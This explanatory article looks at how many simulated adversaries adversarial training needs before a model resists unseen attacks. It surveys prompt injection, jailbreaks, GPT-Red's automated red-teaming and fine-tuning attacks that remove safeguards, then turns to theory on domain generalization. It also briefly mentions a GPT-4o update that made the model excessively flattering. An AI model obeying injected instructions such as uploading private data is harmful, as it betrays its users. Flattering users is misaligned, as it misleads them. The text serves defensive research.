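# How many simulated adversaries safety training needs to resist unseen ones

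## What it means to train against simulated adversaries

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to attack. Developers attack the model while they train it and adjust it to behave properly under those attacks. The method developed around image classifiers in the 2010s, after researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Developers of large language models now use it to defend against hostile text, and a smaller body of research applies it to models that anyone can download and alter.

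A simulated adversary is an attack procedure that the developer runs during training. An unseen adversary is an attack that training left out, and a released model will meet many of these because attackers don't limit themselves to the attacks the developer chose. How many simulated adversaries a model needs to resist unseen ones depends a good deal on what counts as an adversary and how much the unseen attacks differ from the simulated ones.

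### The training loop

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that training adjusts. Training lowers a loss, a score that is high when the model's output is wrong. In ordinary training the developer computes the loss on a batch of examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. Adversarial training puts an attack in front of each such step. For an image classifier the two parts look like this, in a slightly simplified version of the notation in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025):

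$$x_i^{\dagger} = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{B}(x_i,\varepsilon)} L(\theta_t; x, y_i)$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_{\theta} L(\theta_t; x_i^{\dagger}, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an original image, $y_i$ its correct label, $\theta_t$ the weights at step $t$ and $L$ the loss. The upper line is the attack, which searches all images within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original (the set $\mathcal{B}(x_i,\varepsilon)$) for the one on which the model does worst. The lower line is the update, which averages the gradient of the loss, $\nabla_{\theta} L$, over the $m$ attacked images in the batch and moves the weights against that average with step size $\lambda$. The search then starts again on the new weights. Researchers call the simulated attack the inner loop and the weight update around it the outer loop.

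Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote both loops as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the input, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If a developer could push this quantity close to zero, practically no allowed change would fool the model. The guarantee covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$, so Mądry and colleagues begin by specifying which attacks the model should resist. Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack procedure, and how well the trained model has been tested depends on how good that procedure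 is at finding failures.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on weights

An attack can strike a model in two places. It can change what goes into the model, or it can change the model.

Like altered images, jailbreaks and prompt injections belong to the input side, and they are the attacks that most concern developers of language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get round the restrictions on a model's output, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in a piece of fiction. A prompt injection adds instructions that conflict with those of the developer or the user. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the weakness to applications joining untrusted text to trusted instructions in one prompt. The user types the hostile instruction in a direct injection, while in an indirect injection it is in material that the model reads while working. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026)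 gives the example of an instruction hidden in an email or a web page that tricks the model into uploading private data to an outside server.

The training loop for such attacks is similar to the one for images, but a second language model usually searches for the attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. In each round, the training system picks a task and a defending model, marks a spot that an outsider could plausibly write to, such as the body of an email, and gives the attacking model a goal. The attacking model drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. Invalid attacks receive no reward. If the attack is valid, the system inserts it at the marked spot, lets the defender continue, and rewards the attacker for reaching its goal and the defender for finishing its original task. Reinforcement learning,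 which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then updates both models. OpenAI used attacks from the resulting attacking model, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6.

Attacks on weights need a different kind of access. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of data. Companies use it to adapt a model to legal work, for example, but it can also remove a safeguard, a property developers build in to prevent harm. Some safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, and others suppress what it knows about a dangerous subject. A tampering attack changes the model's weights or internal activity, and tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives such an attack.

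Tampering matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can switch off any external filter that comes with the model, and that the developer cannot recall it. OpenAI reverted GPT-4o to its previous version after an update in April 2025 made it excessively flattering, but it cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues also accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make tampering onerous, so claims of tamper resistance mean little without a stated attack budget.

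### Average loss and worst loss

Most developers who take unseen attacks seriously train against several adversaries, and must then decide how to combine them. Call the simulated adversaries $a_1, \dots, a_n$, where $n$ is their number, and let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the model's expected loss, with weights $\theta$, when adversary $a_i$ attacks it. The definition works for both places of attack, since $a_i$ may alter the input or the weights. The two standard objectives are

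$$\text{average: } \min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{worst: } \min_{\theta}\; \max_{1\le i\le n} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Suppose a developer has six adversaries and measures the loss by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the safeguard should prevent. Five of them succeed 2% of the time and the sixth succeeds 50% of the time. An attacker who can choose among them will choose the sixth, so the developer should expect a 50% success rate from that attacker, even though the average of 10% may look tolerable.

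Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider the worst case the more natural measure for security. They make it stricter by taking the maximum over attacks separately for each input before averaging, because someone attacking an image classifier can switch methods from one picture to the next. Their "avg" training strategy uses the attacked examples from all adversaries, while their "max" strategy keeps only the most damaging example for each input. An attacker who fine-tunes a downloaded model has to choose one attack for the whole model, so the maximum over complete attacks fits that case better.

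Minimizing the average over the simulated adversaries is still common. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) does this in Tampering Attack Resistance, a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks. The average also suits theory that treats the adversaries as random draws from some source. But a low average doesn't rule out one disastrous adversary among many harmless ones, even within the training set.

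### Number, variety and strength

A developer might simulate a single fine-tuning attack at six learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, while keeping the harmful data and the number of steps the same. This could count as training against six adversaries or one.

Six runs of one attack with different settings could be counted as six adversaries, because settings matter in practice. Tamirisa and colleagues found that their safeguard held up unevenly against some attacks with learning rates outside the range simulated in training. But all six runs use the same data and method of attack, so they may help little more than a single run would against an attacker with other data or another method. The effect of duplicates also depends on the training objective. Copying an adversary leaves the worst loss unchanged but shifts the average. If five of six adversaries are near-copies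 of each other, the average gives that one attack five-sixths of the weight.

The example is close to real practice. For the version of their method that protects refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues list three training adversaries, which are the same attack at three learning rates. For biosecurity knowledge, they list six, which combine three data set-ups with two learning rates. The count depends on how adversaries are distinguished. These six differ in their settings, but they use only three data set-ups and arguably one method, because every run adjusts all the weights with the same optimization algorithm for 64 steps.

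Variety is therefore a separate quantity from number. A useful unit for measuring it is the attack family, a group of attacks that work in the same way and differ only in settings, wording or data. Developers ultimately want coverage, which is how much of the range of possible attacks the simulated ones represent, and a large number of attacks does not guarantee it. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking and a defending language model together in three runs, which produced 110,592 training attacks. Tava scored variety by converting each attack into a vector and measuring the average distance between attacks that pursued the same harmful request. By the end, that distance had fallen to about 62% of its starting value, while the typical success rate in training had climbed from about 4% to 40%. Rewarding only success evidently favoured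 attacks similar to those that already worked. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which weakens the formal statistics, though the three runs agree closely. The experiment tracked only the attacks and their success, so it is an inference that a repetitive attacker leaves the defender worse prepared.

*TRIDENT* (2025) provides more direct evidence for that step. It built three training sets around the same harmful instructions, two using a single jailbreak tactic each and one using a mixture, and the mixture produced the safest model. The experiment covered only one eight-billion-parameter model and two single-tactic comparisons, but it varied the tactics while keeping the requests fixed. Wallace and colleagues met the same problem when training an attacker. When it trained against one defender, it often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, and a larger group of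 defenders with different weaknesses helped prevent this.

Measuring the variety of attacks by the distances between their vectors can count a change of wording as a new attack, so some researchers count strategies instead. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort a sample of generated attacks into a published list of 35 jailbreak strategies. Adding up the paper's figures shows that five of the 35 strategies account for 99% of the sample. The paper nevertheless describes the repertoire as balanced, because no single strategy made up more than 30%.

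The strength of a simulated adversary is the effort it puts into an attack, measured in optimization steps, queries or computing budget. Training against a weak attack can produce a model that resists only weak attacks. For images, the simplest attack takes one step along the gradient, while the stronger one that Mądry and colleagues favoured starts from random points and takes many small steps. They conjectured that a model trained against this one strong adversary would resist every attack that relies on gradients alone and stays within the same allowed set of changes. If so, using a stronger adversary can partly replace using more of them. In a related result on fine-tuning attacks, Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attack from 8 steps to 64, and the safeguard held out longer against a test attack of 1,000 steps.

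Simulating more attacks also leaves less computing time to make each one strong. A developer with enough compute for 384 simulated fine-tuning steps per update could run six attacks of 64 steps or 48 attacks of 8 steps. Training against the 48 shorter attacks involves more adversaries but could easily produce the worse defence.

### Three grades of unseen attack

"Unseen" covers a wide range too. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, applied the word "unforeseen" to any attack that a model did not meet in training, and found that the image defences of the time gave little protection against such attacks. It helps to separate three grades, because the evidence from image classifiers, language models and open-weight safeguards sorts by them, and success at one grade is weak evidence about the next:

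- **New settings:** the attack belongs to a simulated family but uses another learning rate, wording or dataset.
- **New family:** the attack works in a way that no simulated adversary did.
- **Attack on the finished model:** someone studies the trained model and designs an attack around whatever weaknesses remain.

Narrow training can be a much bigger disadvantage against a new family of attacks than against new settings of a familiar one. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compares a spam filter trained against one attack, which inserts extra characters into a message, with a filter trained against the full set. The narrowly trained filter was at most 2.3 points behind on five other attacks of the same class, 4.0 points behind on an attack that reorders the text, and 19.8 points behind on one that swaps letters for look-alike symbols.

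Deciding where one family ends is a matter of judgement, however. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) sorted its attacks on text classifiers into families in advance, and several of these families worked by inserting text that names one of the possible answers. Training on one of them removed the others almost as well as its own, so the others behaved like new settings of the same family even though they were labelled as new families. In contrast, training on character noise lowered the success of character-noise attacks by only 5.8 points. Experimenters have to set the boundaries before the test, because if they redraw them afterwards so that a family is whatever training transfers across, the claim that training generalizes within a family becomes true by definition.

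An attack can also be new to a model when it combines kinds of image change the model was trained on. Tramèr and Boneh studied an attacker who mixes two such changes, each at reduced size, and showed that some mixtures do more damage than either change alone.

An attack on the finished model differs from both other grades because the attacker responds to the defence, so no list fixed in advance can represent it. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, which included several degrees of novelty, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and all of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with tools. The model withstood between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across these tests. They then let GPT-Red search for new indirect injections against the finished model, and it succeeded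 in fewer than 4% of attempts. This tested the model against an adaptive attacker, but the low figure may partly reflect that the model had trained on GPT-Red attacks in the same style, and an outsider with other methods could do better.

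## How many randomly drawn adversaries are enough

Treating attacks as random draws makes it possible to calculate how many are enough. Suppose a fixed source produces attacks independently of one another, and later attacks on the released model come from the same source. The source might be the users of a popular chatbot, or an automated attacker whose settings never change. A developer can then sample some attacks and calculate how much uncertainty remains about the rest, as a pollster does with voters.

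### A defence fixed in advance

In the simplest case the model is already finished. The developer draws $n$ attacks and the model withstands them all. Let $p$ be the share of the source's attacks that beat the model. Each draw avoids that share with probability $1-p$, so the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that the developer cannot rule out with confidence $1-\delta$ is the one that makes this chance equal to $\delta$:

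$$p_{\max} = 1-\delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. A model that survives 6 random attacks could still lose to about 39% of the source's attacks, and one that survives 26 could lose to 11%. These are upper limits, and the true share may be much lower. Lowering the limit to 5% requires surviving 59 attacks, and lowering it to 1% requires surviving 299. Tamirisa and colleagues list six training adversaries for biosecurity knowledge. Even if those six had been drawn at random and the model had withstood them all, it could still lose to more than a third of the source's attacks.

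### A defence that training chooses

Training is different because it searches for a model that withstands the specific attacks the developer drew. If a million candidate models each lose to half of all attacks, and their results are unrelated, about 15,600 will survive six random attacks by luck. Training could easily settle on one of these.

To allow for the search, let $H$ be the set of candidates, $|H|$ their number and $\gamma$ the largest failure share the developer will accept. A bad candidate is one that loses to more than $\gamma$ of the source. The chance that a particular bad candidate survives all $n$ attacks is at most $(1-\gamma)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\gamma n}$. The chance that any bad candidate survives is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it cannot exceed $|H|e^{-\gamma n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving gives

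$$\gamma = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n} \qquad\text{or}\qquad n = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma}$$

With a million candidates, a 5% failure share and 95% confidence, the developer needs about 337 attacks. That number grows slowly with the number of candidates, and a billion candidates would take about 475.

Neural networks have far more candidates than that. A model with eight billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, and the formula then gives about 1.8 trillion attacks. The formula is useless here because it counts every setting of the weights as a separate candidate, even those that behave the same way.

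A developer can avoid this problem by training on one sample of attacks and testing the finished model on a fresh one. Because the model is fixed before it faces the fresh attacks, 59 of them are again enough for a 5% limit. If the model fails and the developer retrains it, the next test needs new attacks, because reusing the same 59 would make them part of the training. This method also doesn't show how many adversaries training needs to produce a model that passes. To estimate that number, the theory has to count only the differences that matter between candidate models.

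### The domain shattering dimension

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a way to work out how many training domains are enough. Its motivating example is a diagnostic model that learns from patients at a few large hospitals and must then work at others that supplied no data. Each hospital is a domain, or environment, meaning a single distribution of data. The domain sample complexity is the number of environments a learner must see to do well on nearly all others from the same source. A simulated adversary also defines an environment, made up of the examples as they look under its attack.

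In their setting, a distribution $\mathcal{P}$ over a family $\mathcal{G}$ of environments supplies $n$ environments at random, and the learner collects data from each. Write $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$ for the error rate of candidate $h$ in environment $D$, and let $\tau$ be the highest acceptable error rate. The quantity to keep small is the share of environments in which the model does unacceptably badly:

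$$\mathrm{Er}_{\mathcal{P},\tau}(h) = \Pr_{D\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[\mathrm{err}_D(h) > \tau\big]$$

The learner succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it returns a model for which this share is at most $\gamma$. The theory's only assumption about how the environments relate to each other is that some candidate has an error rate of at most $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment the source produces, where $\alpha$ is a safety margin.

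The key quantity is the domain shattering dimension, $d$, which measures how freely the candidates can mix success and failure across environments. It is the size of the largest set of environments that the candidates can shatter. They shatter a set $S$ if, for every subset $E$ of $S$, some candidate has error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every environment in $E$ and above $\tau$ in every other environment in $S$.

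A small invented example shows how it works. Let $\tau$ be 30% and $\alpha$ 10 percentage points, so that a defence passes if an attack succeeds less than 20% of the time and fails if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. There are four candidate defences and three attacks, with these success rates:

| Defence | Misspelled request | Role-play | Role-play in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 12% |
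| B | 5% | 60% | 55% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| D | 50% | 60% | 58% |

Misspelling and role-play form a shattered set, because the four defences show all four combinations of passing and failing. The two role-play attacks do not form one, because no defence passes one and fails the other. Shattering all three attacks would take eight defences with different patterns. The dimension is therefore 2, and it would stay at 2 if the developer added fifty more attacks whose columns looked like the role-play ones. In general, shattering $d$ environments takes $2^d$ candidates, so a million candidates have a dimension of at most 19.

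### How many environments the min-max learner needs

The learner that Dwork and colleagues analyse estimates each candidate's error in each sampled environment to within $\varepsilon$. It then applies the "worst" objective from the previous section and returns the candidate whose worst result is lowest. If some candidate has error of at most $\tau-\alpha-2\varepsilon$ everywhere, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the chosen model $\hat h$ satisfies

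$$\mathrm{Er}_{\mathcal{P},\tau}(\hat h) \le O\!\left(\frac{d\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

The proof resembles the argument for a million candidates. The chosen model passes every sampled environment, since a candidate that passes them all exists and the estimates are accurate enough to find one. The proof must still rule out a bad candidate that passes all $n$ by luck. Dwork and colleagues imagine a second sample of $n$ environments, in which a bad candidate would probably fail more than $\gamma n/2$ times, and pool it with the first. On the $2n$ pooled environments, about $(2n)^{O(d\log n)}$ patterns of passing and failing are enough to describe every candidate, even if there are infinitely many. For any one pattern, a random split puts all the failures into the second sample with probability at most $(1-\gamma/4)^n$. Adding up this probability over the patterns gives the bound,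 with $d\log^2 n$ in place of $\ln|H|$.

The paper does not work out the constant in the $O$, so the bound cannot give a specific figure like 337. Ignoring logarithms, the number of adversaries needed doubles when the dimension doubles or the acceptable failure share is halved.

Many attacks in adversarial training change in response to the model, while patients in the hospital setting do not. The upper bound probably still holds, because its proof uses only a table of errors with one entry for each candidate and environment, and that entry could be the loss after an attack has searched for a weakness or fine-tuned the weights.

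A cleverer learner could manage with fewer environments in some cases. If every environment involves different inputs, a learner may be able to return a model that handles all of them without seeing any, however large the dimension is. To exclude such cases, Dwork and colleagues extend the family slightly. They add one easy environment that every candidate gets right, and they give each shattered environment a twin, which mixes the easy environment with a copy of the original that has all its labels reversed. No model can do well enough on both a shattered environment and its twin.

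Suppose the source usually produces the easy environment and spreads a total probability of $4\gamma$ over $d$ others, each of which might be an original or a twin. The learner must guess about those it has not seen, so it needs to see roughly half of the $d$. On average, $n$ draws contain at most $4\gamma n$ of them, so $\gamma$ must be at least $d/(16n)$. The full lower bound is of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$, which matches the upper bound except for the factor $\log^2 n$. The extension leaves the dimension unchanged, though the lower bound holds for an error threshold slightly stricter than $\tau$. For a developer, the hard case is a source whose attacks are mostly harmless but include many rare kinds, each of which gives the model information that the others do not.

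Dwork and colleagues also bound the domain shattering dimension using the VC dimension, the standard measure of a model class's complexity, which is the largest number of individual inputs that the class can label in every possible way. They prove that the domain shattering dimension is at most of order $v\log(1/\alpha)$ for a class with VC dimension $v$, and that some classes reach this limit. So any class that can learn one environment from a finite number of examples can also learn to generalize from a finite number of environments. The guarantee is weak for large networks, whose VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights.

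The margin $\alpha$ matters a good deal. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, define a similar dimension with a sharp line between passing and failing. Without restrictions on the environments, even linear models with two input features have an infinite dimension. It becomes finite once the environments share enough structure, for instance when the inputs for each label follow bell-shaped distributions whose shape varies between environments only in scale. Their bound also requires more environments, on the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2$, because it covers every candidate, not only those that pass the whole sample. At a failure share of $\gamma = 5\%$, dividing by $\gamma^2$ multiplies the number of environments by 400, while dividing by $\gamma$ multiplies it by 20.

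### Why similar environments need fewer draws

The VC dimension is only an upper bound on the domain shattering dimension, which can be far lower when environments are similar. Dwork and colleagues measure the distance between two environments as the largest difference in any candidate's error between them, counting only candidates that do acceptably in at least one of the two. If every environment in the family is within $\alpha/2$ of one of $m$ representative environments, the dimension is at most $m$. This is because two environments within $\alpha/2$ of the same representative are within $\alpha$ of each other, so no candidate can pass one and fail the other.

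This makes precise the idea that adversaries should be counted by family. If attacks fall into ten families, and a defence that handles one member of a family handles all the others nearly as well, the dimension is at most ten even if the families contain thousands of attacks. The answer-naming attacks in *Antares-Smaug* seem to have behaved like this.

However, the condition has to hold for every model that training might return. If these include a model that has memorized one learning rate and resists fine-tuning only at that rate, two settings of a single attack can be far apart by this measure. The theorem doesn't account for how often training produces such models, so if they are rare in practice, the dimension overstates the number of adversaries needed. Dwork and colleagues also note that the dimension is generally difficult to compute. Another line of theory counts misleading features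 instead.

### The case for training on the worst environment

Dwork and colleagues give an example in which minimizing the average error over pooled data, the more common approach, chooses the wrong hypothesis. One hypothesis has an error rate of 30% in every environment. The other has 0% in half of the environments and 50% in the rest, so average training chooses it for its lower average of 25%. If the highest acceptable error is, say, 35%, the chosen hypothesis fails in half of all environments, while the rejected one never fails. Sampling more environments would not help, because it would only make the estimates of the two averages more precise.

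A developer who trains on the average may therefore see little benefit from adding adversaries and blame the number of adversaries when the problem is the objective. Worst-environment training also has a weakness. If one sampled attack beats every candidate 90% of the time, every candidate's worst failure rate is about 90%, so training barely favors a candidate that handles all the other attacks well.

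Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, offer a compromise in which the model may fail in a chosen share $s$ of the sampled environments. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that meets this weaker standard fails in at most

$$s + C\big(\sqrt{s\,a}+a\big), \qquad a=\frac{d\log^2(2n)+\log(2/\delta)}{n}$$

of the environments the source produces. Here $C$ is a constant, and the theorem counts failures among new environments at a slightly looser error threshold than in the sample. As $n$ grows, $a$ shrinks and the limit approaches $s$, so a developer who tolerates failure on 5% of the training adversaries should expect about the same among new ones.

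The tolerance also reduces the number of labelled examples that training needs. In the worst case, a learner that must perform well in all $n$ environments needs a total number of examples roughly proportional to $n$. With a fixed tolerance, the total no longer depends on $n$, because the learner can check candidates on a random sample of environments. The developer still needs as many adversaries as the dimension requires, but can attack fewer examples with each.

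Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, reaches the less favourable conclusion that the number of examples needed per environment falls as environments are added, but never below a fixed floor. The floor is where Zheng's upper bound becomes small, so it does not prove that every learner needs that much data. The method in *Rural Readiness* is a counterexample for learners with a tolerance.

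### Attack types seen only once

All of these bounds require the developer to know something about the candidates, such as their number or their dimension. The Good-Turing estimate needs only the list of attacks drawn so far. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next draw will be of a type not yet seen. If $f_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once among $n$ draws, the estimate is

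$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is because an attack in the sample, had it arrived last, would have been new only if no other attack in the sample had the same type. The share of attacks that are the only one of their type is therefore a natural estimate of the chance that the next attack will be new. If a red team (people or programs that attack a model to find its faults) collects 200 attacks and 12 types occur once, the estimate is 6%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a guarantee that the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many attacks.

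The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. For example, if each combination of data set-up and learning rate is a type, the six biosecurity adversaries of Tamirisa and colleagues belong to six types that each occur once, and the estimate is 100%. If only the data set-up matters, each type occurs twice and the estimate is zero. Neither figure would mean much here, since the six were chosen deliberately, but a random sample would still require a choice between these definitions. The estimate also concerns whether an attack is of a new type, not whether it succeeds, and a model may withstand a new type of attack or fall to a familiar one.

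Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the estimate while working on the German Enigma cipher, and software testers have since adopted it. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to try to break it. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses the estimate to calculate the remaining risk of a vulnerability after a fuzzing campaign has found none. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing in general as a search for undiscovered species.

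A model may need more than one example of a type to learn from it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore estimates the probability of meeting a situation that appears in the data fewer times than a minimum set by the user. A developer could likewise estimate the probability that the next attack belongs to a family that training covered fewer than, say, twenty times.

The closest use to red teaming so far is in testing AI agents before release. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the probability that the next session will contain a new type of failure. A tester who checks this estimate after every session and stops when it looks low will tend to stop when it is low by chance. Their method therefore gives an upper limit that holds after every session at once, with a chosen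 confidence, so the tester can check as often as they like.

One test of the method used records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified failures that were then sorted into 538 categories. The chance of a new type of failure began at about 15% and fell slowly. With accurate labels, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance was below 10%. These were ordinary failures, not attacks, and the fine-grained categories made new types more common. Still, the result is a reason not to generalise from the 26 attacks that were enough for an 11% limit with a single fixed defence. Most of the difference comes from measuring the chance of new types, because the remaining probability is spread over hundreds of rare types and each sighting removes only one.

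Li and colleagues let the tester define novelty in other ways, for example by counting a failure as new only if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. That definition would suit adversarial training because it ties the count to what the model has learned. They also point out that their limit does not account for severity. A rare failure can be catastrophic, and sampling cannot bound the harm from failures too rare to appear in the sample.

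### Do real attacks behave like random draws?

The numbers so far depend on three assumptions: that the attacks are independent draws from one source, that future attacks come from the same source, and that some available model withstands them all. None holds exactly for the attacks developers use.

Independence fails most visibly when a language model writes the attacks, since such attackers tend to repeat themselves, as Tava's did. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* lists this mode collapse as a standard weakness of the approach. Suppose an attacker produces 1,000 prompts by rewording ten strategies, and a defence stops either every wording of a strategy or none. If a finished model withstands all 1,000, treating the prompts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate at 95% confidence. But the sample contains only ten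 independent draws, so the correct limit is 26%.

Deliberately varying the adversaries is a sensible response, but it also breaks the assumption that they are drawn at random. The quality-diversity method keeps an archive of attacks sorted by strategy and encoding, and tries to fill it. This should improve coverage, but because the archive reserves a place for each category, it is not a random sample of what attackers do, and the percentages do not apply to it. They also do not apply to any list of adversaries that an expert draws up by hand.

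The assumption about future attacks is harder to defend. OpenAI's GPT-Red had a higher average success rate than human red-teamers, yet Wallace and colleagues accept that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it missed. Even a modest change in the mix of attacks can invalidate a guarantee. If every attack becomes at most $B$ times as common as it was in the training source, a failure share of $\gamma$ can grow to $B\gamma$, so 5% can become 50% when $B$ is ten. Li and colleagues can correct for this kind of shift, but only if the tester knows how much more or less common each task has become. Testers don't have that information about attackers, and an attacker who studies the finished model can choose from the failing 5% every time.

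*Rural Readiness* drops the assumption and lets an opponent choose both the training environments and the new one. No learner can then guarantee a low error rate, because identical training environments may provide no useful information about a very different new one. The paper instead gives a relative guarantee. Training rules out the candidate models that do badly in any training environment, and the learner's model will do about as well in the new environment as the worst of the remaining candidates. This guarantee is strong if all the remaining candidates resist the new attack, but useless if some of them fail badly against it.

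This version gives no failure percentages, but it may be the better guide for a developer who picks adversaries by hand. It implies that another adversary is worth adding only if it eliminates candidates that the earlier ones did not. A near-copy of an earlier adversary eliminates almost none, while an attack from a new family may eliminate many. The theory does not determine whether those candidates would have failed against a future attack, so the developer has to judge that.

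The remaining assumption, that some available model withstands every attack, depends on which attacks the developer includes in the source. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, the assumption is false for tampering attacks with no limit on effort. A stated limit on the attacker's effort makes it more plausible. The tolerance in *Rural Readiness* also helps because it allows for a few attacks that nothing can stop, though the model will then fail against a similar share of later attacks. A developer can instead widen the class of models in the hope of including a sufficiently robust one, but a wider class can have a higher dimension, and then training needs more adversaries to find that model.

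## How many environments it takes to rule out misleading cues

If a developer trains a model to refuse hostile requests, and every simulated attack wraps the request in a role-play, the model could learn to judge the request itself or just to refuse role-play. Both habits lower the training loss, but refusing role-play would not stop an attacker who hides the same request in computer code.

The domain shattering dimension describes which environments a model passes and fails, but not which cues it relies on. Another body of theory deals with the cues directly, and with how many environments a learner must see to tell invariant features from misleading ones. An invariant feature has the same relation to the correct answer in every environment, while a misleading feature's relation to the answer changes.

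### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the classifier learns to label green landscapes as cows and fails on a cow at the beach. If the photographs come from two countries, and the cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% of the pictures from the other, that difference is evidence that grass is a misleading cue. Most developers pool and shuffle their data before training, which destroys this evidence.

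Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the environments separate. It divides a model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. If $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$, the method solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

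The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in every training environment. A representation that includes grass violates this constraint because the best classifier for the second country gives grass more weight than the best classifier for the first.

Checking the constraint exactly would mean solving a separate optimization problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty in the practical version, IRMv1:

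$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model, and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The gradient measures how the loss in environment $e$ would change if all the outputs became slightly larger or smaller. A gradient far from zero means the model is overconfident or underconfident in that environment, which happens when it relies on a cue too much or too little for that environment. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes gradients far from zero.

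A small regression problem in the same paper shows why the usual objectives don't find the stable rule. A quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, with noise of variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with noise of variance 1 in both. A least-squares prediction of $Y$ from both quantities gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. A prediction from $X_1$ alone gives $X_1$ a weight of 1 in both. That rule is less accurate on the training data, but it still works if something later changes $X_2$ without changing $Y$.

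The "worst" objective from earlier sections does not solve this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, minimizing the worst loss is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' losses, and a rule that minimizes any such average relies heavily on $X_2$. That rule works well for noise variances between 10 and 20, while the invariant rule works at any variance. Similarly, training on the worst simulated adversary may protect a model against attacks that lie between the simulated ones but leave it relying on a cue that happened to work against all of them.

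IRM can only detect a misleading cue if the cue's usefulness differs between training environments. Two random halves of one dataset technically count as two environments, but every cue is equally useful in both, so the second half doesn't help IRM detect misleading cues.

### Each environment adds one constraint

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The invariant features $z_c$ and the misleading features $z_e$ follow bell-shaped distributions around averages that depend on the label:

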